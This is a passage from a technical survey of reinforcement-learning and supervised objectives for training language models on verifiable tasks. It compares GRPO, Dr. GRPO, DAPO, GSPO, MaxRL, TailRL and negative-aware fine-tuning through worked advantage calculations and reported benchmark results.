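Dividing by length lets the policy reduce the penalty for a wrong answer by writing more. Suppose two of the six wrong answers to the maths question have 200 and 1,000 tokens. GRPO gives both an advantage of −0.58, but after the division each token of the longer answer gets only a fifth as much downward push. Among correct answers, the bias favours short ones. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum answer length.

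Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH questions with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the reward levelled off, while Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without losing accuracy. Part of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers may therefore have come from the formula rather than better reasoning. All five open-source versions of PPO that they examined also divided by answer length.

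Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages in the maths example return to 0.75 and −0.25. Apart from a constant factor, these are the same advantages as in REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an older method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

Liu and colleagues objected to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. *What Broke & Why* goes further, saying that GRPO puts the most emphasis on questions where nearly all the answers are correct or nearly all are wrong, which is true of single advantages but not of the whole update. GRPO's update is a multiple of the contrast between correct and wrong answers, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the multiplier as the standard deviation. For Dr. GRPO, the multiplier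 is the standard deviation squared. With four of eight answers correct, the multipliers are 0.50 for GRPO and 0.25 for Dr. GRPO. With one correct, they are 0.33 and 0.11. Both methods give the contrast the most weight when half the answers are correct, and GRPO's division only reduces how much that weight falls for easier or harder questions.

### A defence of the standard deviation

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to choose step sizes. Training can take long steps where a function is nearly straight, but long steps overshoot where it curves sharply, so a standard choice is to make the step size inversely proportional to the curvature. They proved that the curvature of a question's pass rate $p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$, the variance of the question's rewards. Training can therefore take longer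 steps on questions with low variance, and dividing by the standard deviation lengthens those steps.

The paper's main theorem gives GRPO a better convergence guarantee than plain policy gradient if the standard deviation, averaged over questions and training steps, is below 0.4. The theorem covers a simplified model with exact gradients, one correct answer per question, and no interaction between questions. The last assumption matters most because it rules out progress on one question hindering progress on another, which is when a difficulty bias does harm. In the paper's training runs, the gradients of different questions were nearly independent at first but became more closely linked later.

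The experiments show a limited benefit from dividing by the standard deviation. On GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it made no difference for the first 100 steps. By step 300, training accuracy was higher than with plain policy gradient by about 3 points on easy questions and 7 on hard ones, but the gap then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that had already solved most of its training questions, the two methods ended level. Dividing by the standard deviation seems to help when the unsolved questions differ in difficulty, but the argument for it does not support dividing by length.

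### DAPO: clipping, filtering and averaging

In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried to match DeepSeek's RL run on Qwen2.5-32B, which had scored 47% on AIME 2024. With plain GRPO, they reached only 30%. The policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell quickly, and the answers in some groups were nearly identical.

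The researchers traced this partly to clipping. With the usual limit of 1.2 on the likelihood ratio, training stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. A token that starts at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Common tokens could therefore keep gaining probability while rare ones stayed rare. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 but leaves the lower limit at 0.8, because reducing it would let training push the probabilities of some tokens down to zero.

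DAPO also discards every question whose answers are all correct or all wrong, since their advantages are zero, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. It averages the loss over all tokens in a group, whereas GRPO averages within each answer first. In a group with one answer of 200 tokens and one of 1,000, GRPO gives each answer half the weight, and DAPO gives the longer one five sixths. Averaging over tokens removes the length bias, as Dr. GRPO does, but DAPO still divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

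Marking answers wrong because they run past the maximum length can punish sound reasoning that was merely long. DAPO first left such answers out of the loss, then added a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480. It also dropped the KL penalty.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + leaving out cut-off answers | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
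| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + averaging over tokens | 42 |
| + filtering questions (full DAPO) | 50 |

The full method passed DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. The changes were added in only one order in the table, so the 8 points from filtering are what it gained on top of all the others. Gains of 1 or 2 points are also hard to trust on a 30-problem test, though the researchers found that averaging over tokens made training more stable.

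### GSPO: one ratio for the whole answer

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, blamed GRPO's token-level likelihood ratios for runs that collapsed and could not be rescued. Each ratio rests on a single sampled token, so it is noisy, and the noise builds up over long answers. Since the reward applies to the whole answer, they argued, the ratio should too. Their method, GSPO, uses

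$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

which is the geometric mean of the answer's token ratios. GSPO clips $s_i$ to a very narrow range, from 0.9997 to 1.0004 in their experiments. For a 500-token answer, the upper limit lets the whole answer become about 1.22 times as likely.

The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts, called experts, for each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a single gradient step changed about 10% of the experts used for the same answer, and token probabilities shifted sharply. GRPO needed a workaround that stored the old choice of experts and reused it. GSPO trained stably without this workaround and scored higher for the same computation. Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

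GSPO's advantage probably comes from which answers it leaves out of the update, rather than from weighting the rest by its new ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the ratio as a weight but kept the clipping of whole answers, and the learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped. The clipping range is so narrow that most unclipped ratios are almost exactly 1, so weighting by them changes little.

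### Better accuracy, lower coverage

These changes make training more stable or more accurate. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether RL with verifiers also lets a model solve questions it could not solve before. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with sample counts reaching the hundreds or higher per question.

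The RL-trained models scored higher at pass@1, but their base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. Base models also overtook a model trained with Dr. GRPO and one trained with DAPO, although both had started far ahead. In one run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. However, a model distilled from R1 stayed above its base model at every $k$.

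Lucky guesses do not explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the hardest GSM8K questions it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. Sampling more randomly from the RL-trained models recovered only part of the loss. They concluded that RL makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but adds no new ones. However, they used only two problems to measure how likely the base model was to write the RL-trained model's answers, so that part of their evidence is thin.

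On any one question, pass@k rises whenever the pass rate rises. Coverage over a whole test can therefore fall only if the model gets worse at some questions while it improves at others, so how an objective weights questions could greatly affect coverage.

### MaxRL: maximising the log pass rate

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) changes how training divides effort between hard and easy problems. Plain RL with a verifier maximises the average pass rate. A pass rate is the likelihood that the model produces a correct answer, and supervised learning would maximise the logarithm of that likelihood. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much to the average as a rise from 0.90 to 0.91, but it increases the logarithm by 0.69 rather than 0.01.

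The two goals are connected by a series:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Since $(1-p)^k$ is 1 minus pass@k, taking gradients gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}3 + \cdots$$

Plain RL keeps only the first term. The later terms reward the model for solving a question at least once in several tries, and they matter most when $p$ is small. MaxRL keeps the first $T$ terms, so it is plain RL at $T = 1$ and approaches maximum likelihood as $T$ grows.

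Estimating each term separately would be awkward, but there is a shortcut. Dividing the policy gradient, $\nabla_\theta p$, by $p$ gives the average log-likelihood gradient over correct answers alone:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ is correct}\big].$$

With $N$ samples, of which $K$ are correct, MaxRL therefore adds up the gradients of the correct answers and divides by $K$, where REINFORCE divides by $N$. If no answer is correct, it makes no update. The chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^N$, so the average update is

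$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p,$$

which is exactly the first $N$ terms of the series. In plain RL, more samples only make the estimate less noisy. In MaxRL, they also bring the objective closer to maximum likelihood. *RL2ML* (2026) builds a wider family of objectives that keeps this exact match between the number of samples and the goal.

In supervised terms, this is rejection fine-tuning on newly sampled answers, with the same total weight for every question that has at least one successful answer. This makes RL close enough to SFT that both could use the same likelihood loss.

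### The weight on each question

All these objectives have a gradient of the form $w(p)\,\nabla_\theta p$, averaged over questions, and differ only in the weight $w(p)$. The weight is 1 for plain RL, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO with large groups, and $1/p$ for maximum likelihood.

| Pass rate | Plain RL | GRPO | MaxRL with 8 samples | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 100 |
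| 0.25 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO's weight rises again for questions that the model almost always solves. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this contributes to lost coverage when a dataset contains many easy questions, but they did not test this. The table overstates GRPO's weight on hard questions because the GRPO column assumes very large groups. With groups of eight, the weight at a pass rate of 0.01 is only about 2.6.

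In practice MaxRL also subtracts a baseline to reduce noise. This changes one line of code, which now subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by that average instead of the standard deviation. In the maths example the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets 0.75/0.25 = 3 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.25 = −1. Skipping groups without a success, along with their baseline, drops one term of the series, so eight samples give the first seven.

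| Correct answers out of 8 | Dr. GRPO (correct, wrong) | GRPO (correct, wrong) | MaxRL (correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88, −0.13 | 2.65, −0.38 | 7, −1 |
| 2 | 0.75, −0.25 | 1.73, −0.58 | 3, −1 |
| 4 | 0.50, −0.50 | 1.00, −1.00 | 1, −1 |
| 7 | 0.13, −0.88 | 0.38, −2.65 | 0.14, −1 |

MaxRL gives more weight than GRPO to a lone success in a group and less to a lone mistake. MaxRL divides by the group's average reward, which cancels the scale of the rewards, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does.

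### Experiments with MaxRL

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on ImageNet classification, where minimizing the ordinary cross-entropy loss is exact maximum likelihood training. They gave a ResNet-50 a reward of 1 for predicting the right class and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE hardly improved from its low starting accuracy, even with many samples per image. MaxRL came close to the performance of cross-entropy training as the number of samples grew.

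They then trained a 3-million-parameter model to find paths through a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128, at every $k$ they measured. With GRPO and RLOO, pass@k was almost the same as pass@1, so drawing more answers barely helped.

In the GSM8K experiment, a 360-million-parameter model was trained on a small fixed dataset for up to 50 epochs. GRPO and RLOO learned faster and reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, but their coverage fell steeply. MaxRL overtook them after about 30 epochs, and its coverage stayed above the starting model's for much of the run.

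The largest test trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths questions for 1,000 steps, with 16 samples per question. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, it also had higher coverage than both the GRPO-trained model and the base model. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, MaxRL sampled 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficiently as GRPO. This helps with code or formal proofs, where a program can check answers, but much less where nobody can check the samples.

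The models were small and the runs fairly short. Tajwar and colleagues also trained strictly on-policy, so it is still unclear how well MaxRL works with the reused batches and clipping found in most large systems.

### Does RL have to lose coverage?

The MaxRL results count against the strongest reading of Yue and colleagues, that lost coverage is a general property of RL with verifiers. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) adds a different kind of evidence by training Qwen3-1.7B with a maximum-likelihood loss on the answers sampled during GRPO, RLOO and MaxRL runs, in their original order. This recovered the performance of the original runs and gave higher pass@k at large $k$. Since the answers were the same, the loss function must account for some of the difference in pass@k.

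However, later measurements confirm the finding for ordinary GRPO. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) used 3,000 new problems and up to 4,096 samples each, because an earlier test with 1,000 problems and 256 samples had been too small to be conclusive. All four GRPO-trained models fell behind the base model after roughly 200 samples and stayed behind, while a model trained with SFT stayed ahead.

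Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but interpret it differently. If one of eight answers is correct, pass@256 for that question is already almost exactly 1, so further training on it cannot improve coverage and may damage other questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 epochs on MATH. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of that loss with almost no reduction in pass@1.

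Some questions that the base model had failed in all 256 tries also became solvable during training, but more went from solvable to unsolvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on questions with no success in eight samples, pass@256 on hard benchmarks rose above the base model's. Such questions can still produce an update in their set-up because a wrong answer earns −1, but they produce no update in any method that subtracts the group's average reward, including MaxRL.

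Whether RL adds new abilities also depends on the task. Yue and colleagues had suggested that it might if the model could act over several turns and learn from the results. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found support for this. In multi-turn tasks such as navigating a grid or repairing code, models trained with GRPO or PPO stayed ahead of their base models even at large $k$. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that on questions the base model can already solve, RL mostly sharpens its choice among known solutions, and that new behaviour is most likely at the edge of what the model can do.

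### TailRL: graded rewards

MaxRL needs rewards of 0 or 1. Many tasks have graded rewards, such as how much faster a rewritten program runs. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extended MaxRL to these by turning one graded reward into many pass-or-fail tests. For rewards between 0 and 1, let $p(\tau)$ be the chance that an answer scores above a threshold $\tau$. The average reward is the area under this curve, and TailRL takes the logarithm first:

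$$J_{\text{RL}} = \int_0^1 p(\tau)\, d\tau, \qquad J_{\text{TailRL}} = \int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

Each threshold then has weight $1/p(\tau)$, so scores the model rarely reaches get more weight. The gradient is a series like MaxRL's, with pass@k replaced by the expected best reward among $k$ samples. If all rewards are 0 or 1, every threshold is the same test and TailRL becomes MaxRL.

TailRL computes the weights by splitting the credit for each threshold equally among the answers that pass it. Suppose four programs score 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Three of them pass every threshold below 0.5, so they share 0.5 of credit and get 0.17 each. Only the best passes the thresholds above 0.5, so it also gets the other 0.5, for a total of 0.67. After subtracting the average weight of 0.25, the best program has an advantage of 0.42 and the two middling ones have −0.08. Plain RL would instead subtract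 the average reward of 0.5 from each score, giving the best program 0.5 and the middling ones 0, so only TailRL discourages the middling programs.

This helped most when good answers were rare. In a maze task where the starting model found a shortest path in only 0.01% of its attempts, TailRL learned to solve the mazes, while GRPO and RLOO did not improve reliably. As the starting rate approached 1%, the methods' performance became similar. In a task that required clicking the right place on a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1, but TailRL needed only 8 samples to match RLOO's pass@1024 with a 3-billion-parameter model, and only 4 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

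The methods differed most clearly when the task was to speed up C++ programs. A correct program earned a reward equal to its speed-up, so copying the input earned 1, and a wrong program earned 0. At first, only 2.1% of the model's programs were both correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input, with over 98% of programs correct and an average reward just below 1. TailRL's average reward rose to 2.92, so it beat GRPO and RLOO even on average reward, which those methods are designed to maximize. The best of 1,024 TailRL samples ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average, although a single TailRL sample was less likely to be correct than a copy of the input.

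## Negative-aware fine-tuning: a supervised loss for wrong answers

Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) trains a language model with a supervised loss on its own answers, including the wrong ones. It extends rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which discards wrong answers. NFT treats the wrong answers as samples from a second policy whose probabilities are computed from the model's own, so fitting that policy to them also trains the model. Its update can be identical to GRPO's when the answers are freshly sampled.

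### Rejection fine-tuning

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used an early form of RFT to teach GPT-J to reason before answering. GPT-J wrote one solution to each question, and they kept the solutions that ended in the correct answer. They fine-tuned the original pretrained model on these, had the new model attempt the questions again, and repeated this until accuracy stopped improving. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the 6-billion-parameter model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times as large.

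The cycle stalled once the model could solve no new questions, because it learned only from correct solutions. Zelikman and colleagues therefore put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, asked the model for reasoning that led to it, and trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed.

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to human preferences. The method samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the current model on it. It needs only one network in memory at a time, while PPO needs four. It uses only the ranking of the answers, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter, but it keeps the top-ranked answer even when all of them are bad. For mathematics, *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) collected correct solutions that reached the same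 answer by different calculations, which gives the model several demonstrations per question.

RFT tends to favour easy questions. If every correct answer has the same weight, a question with seven correct answers out of eight counts seven times as much as a question with one.

### How much do the wrong answers matter?

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared RAFT with RL on maths questions, using a verifier and fresh answers in every round. It also tested RAFT++, which adds PPO's likelihood ratio and clipping. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks.

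| Method | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ almost matched GRPO. It learned faster at first, but after about 100 rounds its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. By then the entropy of the RAFT++ policy had collapsed, so its answers were too similar for it to find better ones.

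REINFORCE did worse than RAFT++ even though it also trained on wrong answers. It gave them a reward of −1 with no baseline, so a question with only wrong answers produced a large update that lowered the probability of all of them without favouring any other answer. Most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE came from ignoring such questions.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap between RFT and GRPO after training Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 program-generated counting problems. RFT sampled 192 answers to each problem at the start, and GRPO spread the same number over 300 steps. GRPO beat RFT by 8.4 points when all the problems were easy and by 9.2 points on a mixture of difficulties, even though Chaudhry tuned only RFT. On the mixture, only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers that RFT kept came from the hardest third of the problems, and most of GRPO's gain was on hard problems.

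The two studies probably differ largely because of how often the model wrote new answers. In a further test on problems that the base model could sometimes solve, GRPO led by 10.9 points, and Chaudhry closed 3.2 points of that gap by running RFT in three rounds with new answers each time. Xiong and colleagues resampled far more often. Chaudhry's experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the wrong answers, and it covers only one artificial task and one model.

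### Splitting the policy in two

Simply lowering the log-likelihood of wrong answers can ruin a model, as unlikelihood training did in the first DPO experiments. Chen and colleagues introduced NFT in 2025 with a different approach, which starts from the fact that the policy is a mixture of a distribution over correct answers and a distribution over wrong ones.

Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that wrote the answers and $p$ its pass rate on the question. Sorting its answers with a verifier gives two distributions: $\pi^+$, the distribution of its correct answers, and $\pi^-$, the distribution of its wrong ones. Sampling from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the same as drawing from $\pi^+$ with probability $p$ and from $\pi^-$ otherwise, so

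$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) = p\,\pi^+(y \mid x) + (1-p)\,\pi^-(y \mid x).$$

The goal is to train the model $\pi_\theta$ to match $\pi^+$. If it did, the equation would determine the wrong-answer policy too. Chen and colleagues therefore put $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^+$ and solve for the other term:

$$\pi^-_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) - p\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{1-p}.$$

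The only adjustable part of this implicit policy is $\pi_\theta$, so there is no separate network to train. Because $\pi_\theta$ appears with a minus sign, making a wrong answer more likely under $\pi^-_\theta$ makes it less likely under the model.

Suppose the model can write only the eight answers to the maths question, each with probability 0.125. The table shows the two distributions and the formula's results if training has raised the probability of each correct answer to 0.2 and lowered that of each wrong answer to 0.1.

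| | $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | $\pi^+$ | $\pi^-$ | $\pi_\theta$ partway through training | Implicit $\pi^-_\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 correct answers | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Each of the 6 wrong answers | 0.125 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.1 | 0.133 |

Maximum likelihood training on the wrong answers raises 0.133 towards 0.167. The formula gives 0.167 only when the model assigns each wrong answer a probability of 0, so that the two correct answers share all the probability.

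With $\rho$ for the likelihood ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$, the loss for one answer is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NFT}} = \begin{cases} -\log \rho & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\[4pt] -\log \dfrac{1 - p\rho}{1-p} & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The first line is the SFT loss and the second is the negative log-likelihood of the wrong answer under the implicit policy, each plus a constant. The loss also accepts graded rewards between 0 and 1.

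Chen and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution, training on wrong answers alone leads to $\pi_\theta = \pi^+$. Maximum likelihood makes $\pi^-_\theta$ equal to $\pi^-$, and the mixture equation then implies that $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^+$. But RFT also leads to $\pi^+$ under the same assumptions, so the theorem doesn't show that wrong answers add anything to the correct ones. NFT's advantage must arise when data and training steps are limited.

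### The penalty on a wrong answer

To compare NFT with the earlier methods, we need its weight on the log-likelihood gradient. Differentiating the loss gives a weight of 1 for a correct answer and $-p\rho/(1-p\rho)$ for a wrong one. NFT multiplies both by a prompt weight $\omega$, which is the same for all answers to one question. Chen and colleagues used $\omega = 1-p$ in their main runs, which is 0.75 in the example.

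The algorithm also limits the fraction inside the second logarithm. If the fraction falls below a clip value $c$, the algorithm divides by $c$ instead when computing the gradient. Unlike PPO's clipping, this never sets the gradient to zero. The table shows the weight on a wrong answer in the example, with Dr. GRPO's weight under PPO's usual clipping range for comparison.

| Likelihood ratio $\rho$ | $\dfrac{1-p\rho}{1-p}$ | Loss without a limit | Weight without a limit | Weight with $c = 1$ | Dr. GRPO's weight |
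|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.17 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | −0.45 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.10 | −2.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | infinite | infinite | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The push weakens as a wrong answer becomes less likely, which doesn't happen with the simple log-likelihood loss. It grows as the answer becomes more likely, until the logarithm fails at a ratio of 4. The old policy wrote correct answers a quarter of the time, so removing every wrong answer could make a correct one at most four times as likely. A wrong answer with a ratio of 4 would have a probability of 0 under the implicit policy, even though the model has just produced it as a wrong answer, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. In general the limit is $1/p$. When seven out of eight answers are correct, the limit is only 1.14, so on easy questions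 a small rise in a wrong answer's probability is enough to reach it.

A clip value near zero keeps penalties finite but still allows very large ones. With $c = 0.01$, the weight at a ratio of 4 would be −100, while each correct answer has a weight of 0.75. Chen and colleagues found that values near zero made the model worse, and settled on 1.0. One likely reason is that wrong answers contain many good steps. Training on correct answers raises the probability of those steps wherever they occur, and a very small clip value would then penalize them heavily in wrong answers.

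With a clip value of 1.0, NFT gives wrong answers the same weight as Dr. GRPO when the ratio is 1 or more. Below 1, NFT's weight shrinks gradually, whereas PPO's clipping cuts the weight to zero at 0.8. For correct answers, NFT's weight stays at 0.75 for every ratio, while Dr. GRPO's grows with the ratio and drops to zero at the upper clipping limit.

In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a simpler way to keep the loss on wrong answers from falling without limit. They keep the logarithm for correct answers, but for wrong ones they use the probability itself, which cannot fall below 0. NFT behaves similarly for small ratios, since $\log(1-p\rho)$ is then close to $-p\rho$. In tests on a fixed set of sampled answers to MATH questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 37.0% accuracy with RIFT and 25.6% with RFT, and a 7-billion-parameter one averaged 48.7% and 45.8%. They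 trained RFT at five times RIFT's learning rate and with different software, so the loss may not account for the whole difference.

### The algorithm

Each round of NFT has four steps.

1. The current model writes several answers to each question, and the program stores the probability of every token.
2. A verifier marks each answer 1 or 0, and the average mark becomes the estimate of $p$.
3. The program drops questions whose answers are all correct or all wrong.
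4. The model trains on the remaining answers for several gradient steps, and the updated model writes the answers for the next round.

The stored probabilities replace $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so only one copy of the model has to be in memory. Negative-aware fine-tuning uses no reference model, value network or KL penalty.

The ratio for a whole answer is too unstable to use, so Chen and colleagues compute the loss for each token and add up the results:

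$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{x,\,y} \omega(x) \sum_t \left[ r \log \rho_t + (1-r) \log \max\!\left(\frac{1-p\rho_t}{1-p},\; c\right) \right],$$

where $r$ is the verifier's mark, and the gradient passes through the maximum as described above.

This step is an approximation, because the mixture equation with the question's pass rate holds for whole answers. For a single token, the correct value of $p$ would be the chance of success given the text so far, which PPO's value network tries to predict. If a token completes the right equation and raises that chance from 0.25 to 0.6, NFT still uses 0.25 for the rest of the answer.

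### When NFT and GRPO are the same

Immediately after sampling, the model has not yet changed and every ratio is 1. The weight on a wrong answer is then $-\omega p/(1-p)$, and the weight on a correct answer is $\omega$. If we choose $\omega = \sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, they become

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \quad \text{for correct answers}, \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \quad \text{for wrong ones.}$$

GRPO's advantages are $(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a correct answer and $-p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a wrong one, which simplify to the same two expressions, $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The supervised loss therefore gives GRPO's normalised advantages without an explicit baseline.

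Other prompt weights give other methods.

| Prompt weight $\omega$ | Value in the example | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | Same weights as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 1 | 1 | −0.33 | – |
| $1-p$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | Dr. GRPO |
| $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ | 1.73 | 1.73 | −0.58 | GRPO |
| $(1-p)/p$ | 3 | 3 | −1 | MaxRL |

Chen and colleagues tested the first three weights. The two that favour hard questions did about equally well, and both did better than the constant weight. The fourth follows from the same formula.

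The match requires rewards of 0 or 1, a clip value no greater than 1, the right prompt weight, and the same averaging over tokens in both methods. The ratios must also be exactly 1, which is true only for the first gradient step on a batch. The NFT experiments took 16 steps per batch, so for most of training the two methods differed in how they treated tokens whose probability had changed.

### Results in mathematics

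Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on DAPO-Math-17k, a public set of about 17,000 maths questions with integer answers. Each round used 512 questions with 16 answers per question, and the NFT runs lasted 320 rounds, or just over 5,000 gradient steps. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 and the average over six maths benchmarks.

| Method | 7B: AIME 2024 (%) | 7B: average (%) | 32B: AIME 2024 (%) | 32B: average (%) |
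|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 31.6 | 4.1 | 29.6 |
| RFT | 33.7 | 48.3 | 29.9 | 52.8 |
| DPO, repeated | 29.8 | 48.9 | – | – |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 49.5 | – | – |
| Dr. GRPO | 31.8 | 49.8 | – | – |
| DAPO | 33.1 | 51.2 | 44.1 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 32.0 | 51.7 | 37.8 | 59.2 |

On average, NFT did as well as DAPO, the best of the RL methods, at both model sizes. A supervised loss can therefore match RL when it has the same questions, verifier and supply of fresh answers. But on AIME 2024, DAPO led by 6 points with the larger model, and RFT had the best score with the smaller one.

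The comparison with DAPO is the fairest in the table, since NFT used DAPO's code, its question filter and most of its settings. GRPO and Dr. GRPO ran without the filter but trained for more rounds to compensate. The "DPO" entry was a variant for more than two answers that needed an extra SFT term to keep it stable.

The gap between NFT and RFT is the best evidence for the value of wrong answers, but it probably overstates that value. The RFT runs left out the wrong answers and used a constant prompt weight, which Chen and colleagues had found to be worse. The prompt weight may account for some of the gap, which was 3.4 points at 7 billion parameters and 6.4 points at 32 billion.

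At both model sizes, entropy fell during the RFT runs and rose with NFT and DAPO. The fall under RFT is consistent with the entropy collapse that Xiong and colleagues saw in RAFT++. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that wrong answers in GRPO mainly counteract the updates from correct ones, which helps keep the model exploring.

Even so, most of the improvement came from correct answers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, RFT achieved 23.2 of NFT's 29.6 points of improvement, or about 80%. Chen and colleagues suggest that learning from mistakes helps larger models more, because the gap between RFT and NFT was wider at 32 billion parameters. But the smaller model was a version of Qwen already specialised in mathematics and the larger one was not, so size may not explain the wider gap. All the runs used Qwen models and maths questions, so they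 provide no evidence about code, conversation or other model families.

### DiffusionNFT: image generation

Many image models turn random noise into a picture over a series of small steps. Computing the probability of the finished picture takes a lot of computation, which is a problem for any method built on likelihood ratios. FlowGRPO, an adaptation of GRPO to these models, avoids this computation by adding randomness to every step and treating each step as an action with a known probability. But it has to store all the intermediate images and can't use the fastest samplers.

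Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, avoided likelihoods by going back to the way these models learn in pretraining. There, the training program mixes a clean image $x_0$ with noise $z$ to get $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t z$, and the network learns to predict the "velocity" $v = z - x_0$ from the mixture. The loss is the squared error. DiffusionNFT does the same with images the model has generated itself. In its simplest setting, the loss is

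$$\mathcal{L} = r\,\big\|v_\theta - v\big\|^2 + (1-r)\,\big\|(2v_{\text{old}} - v_\theta) - v\big\|^2,$$

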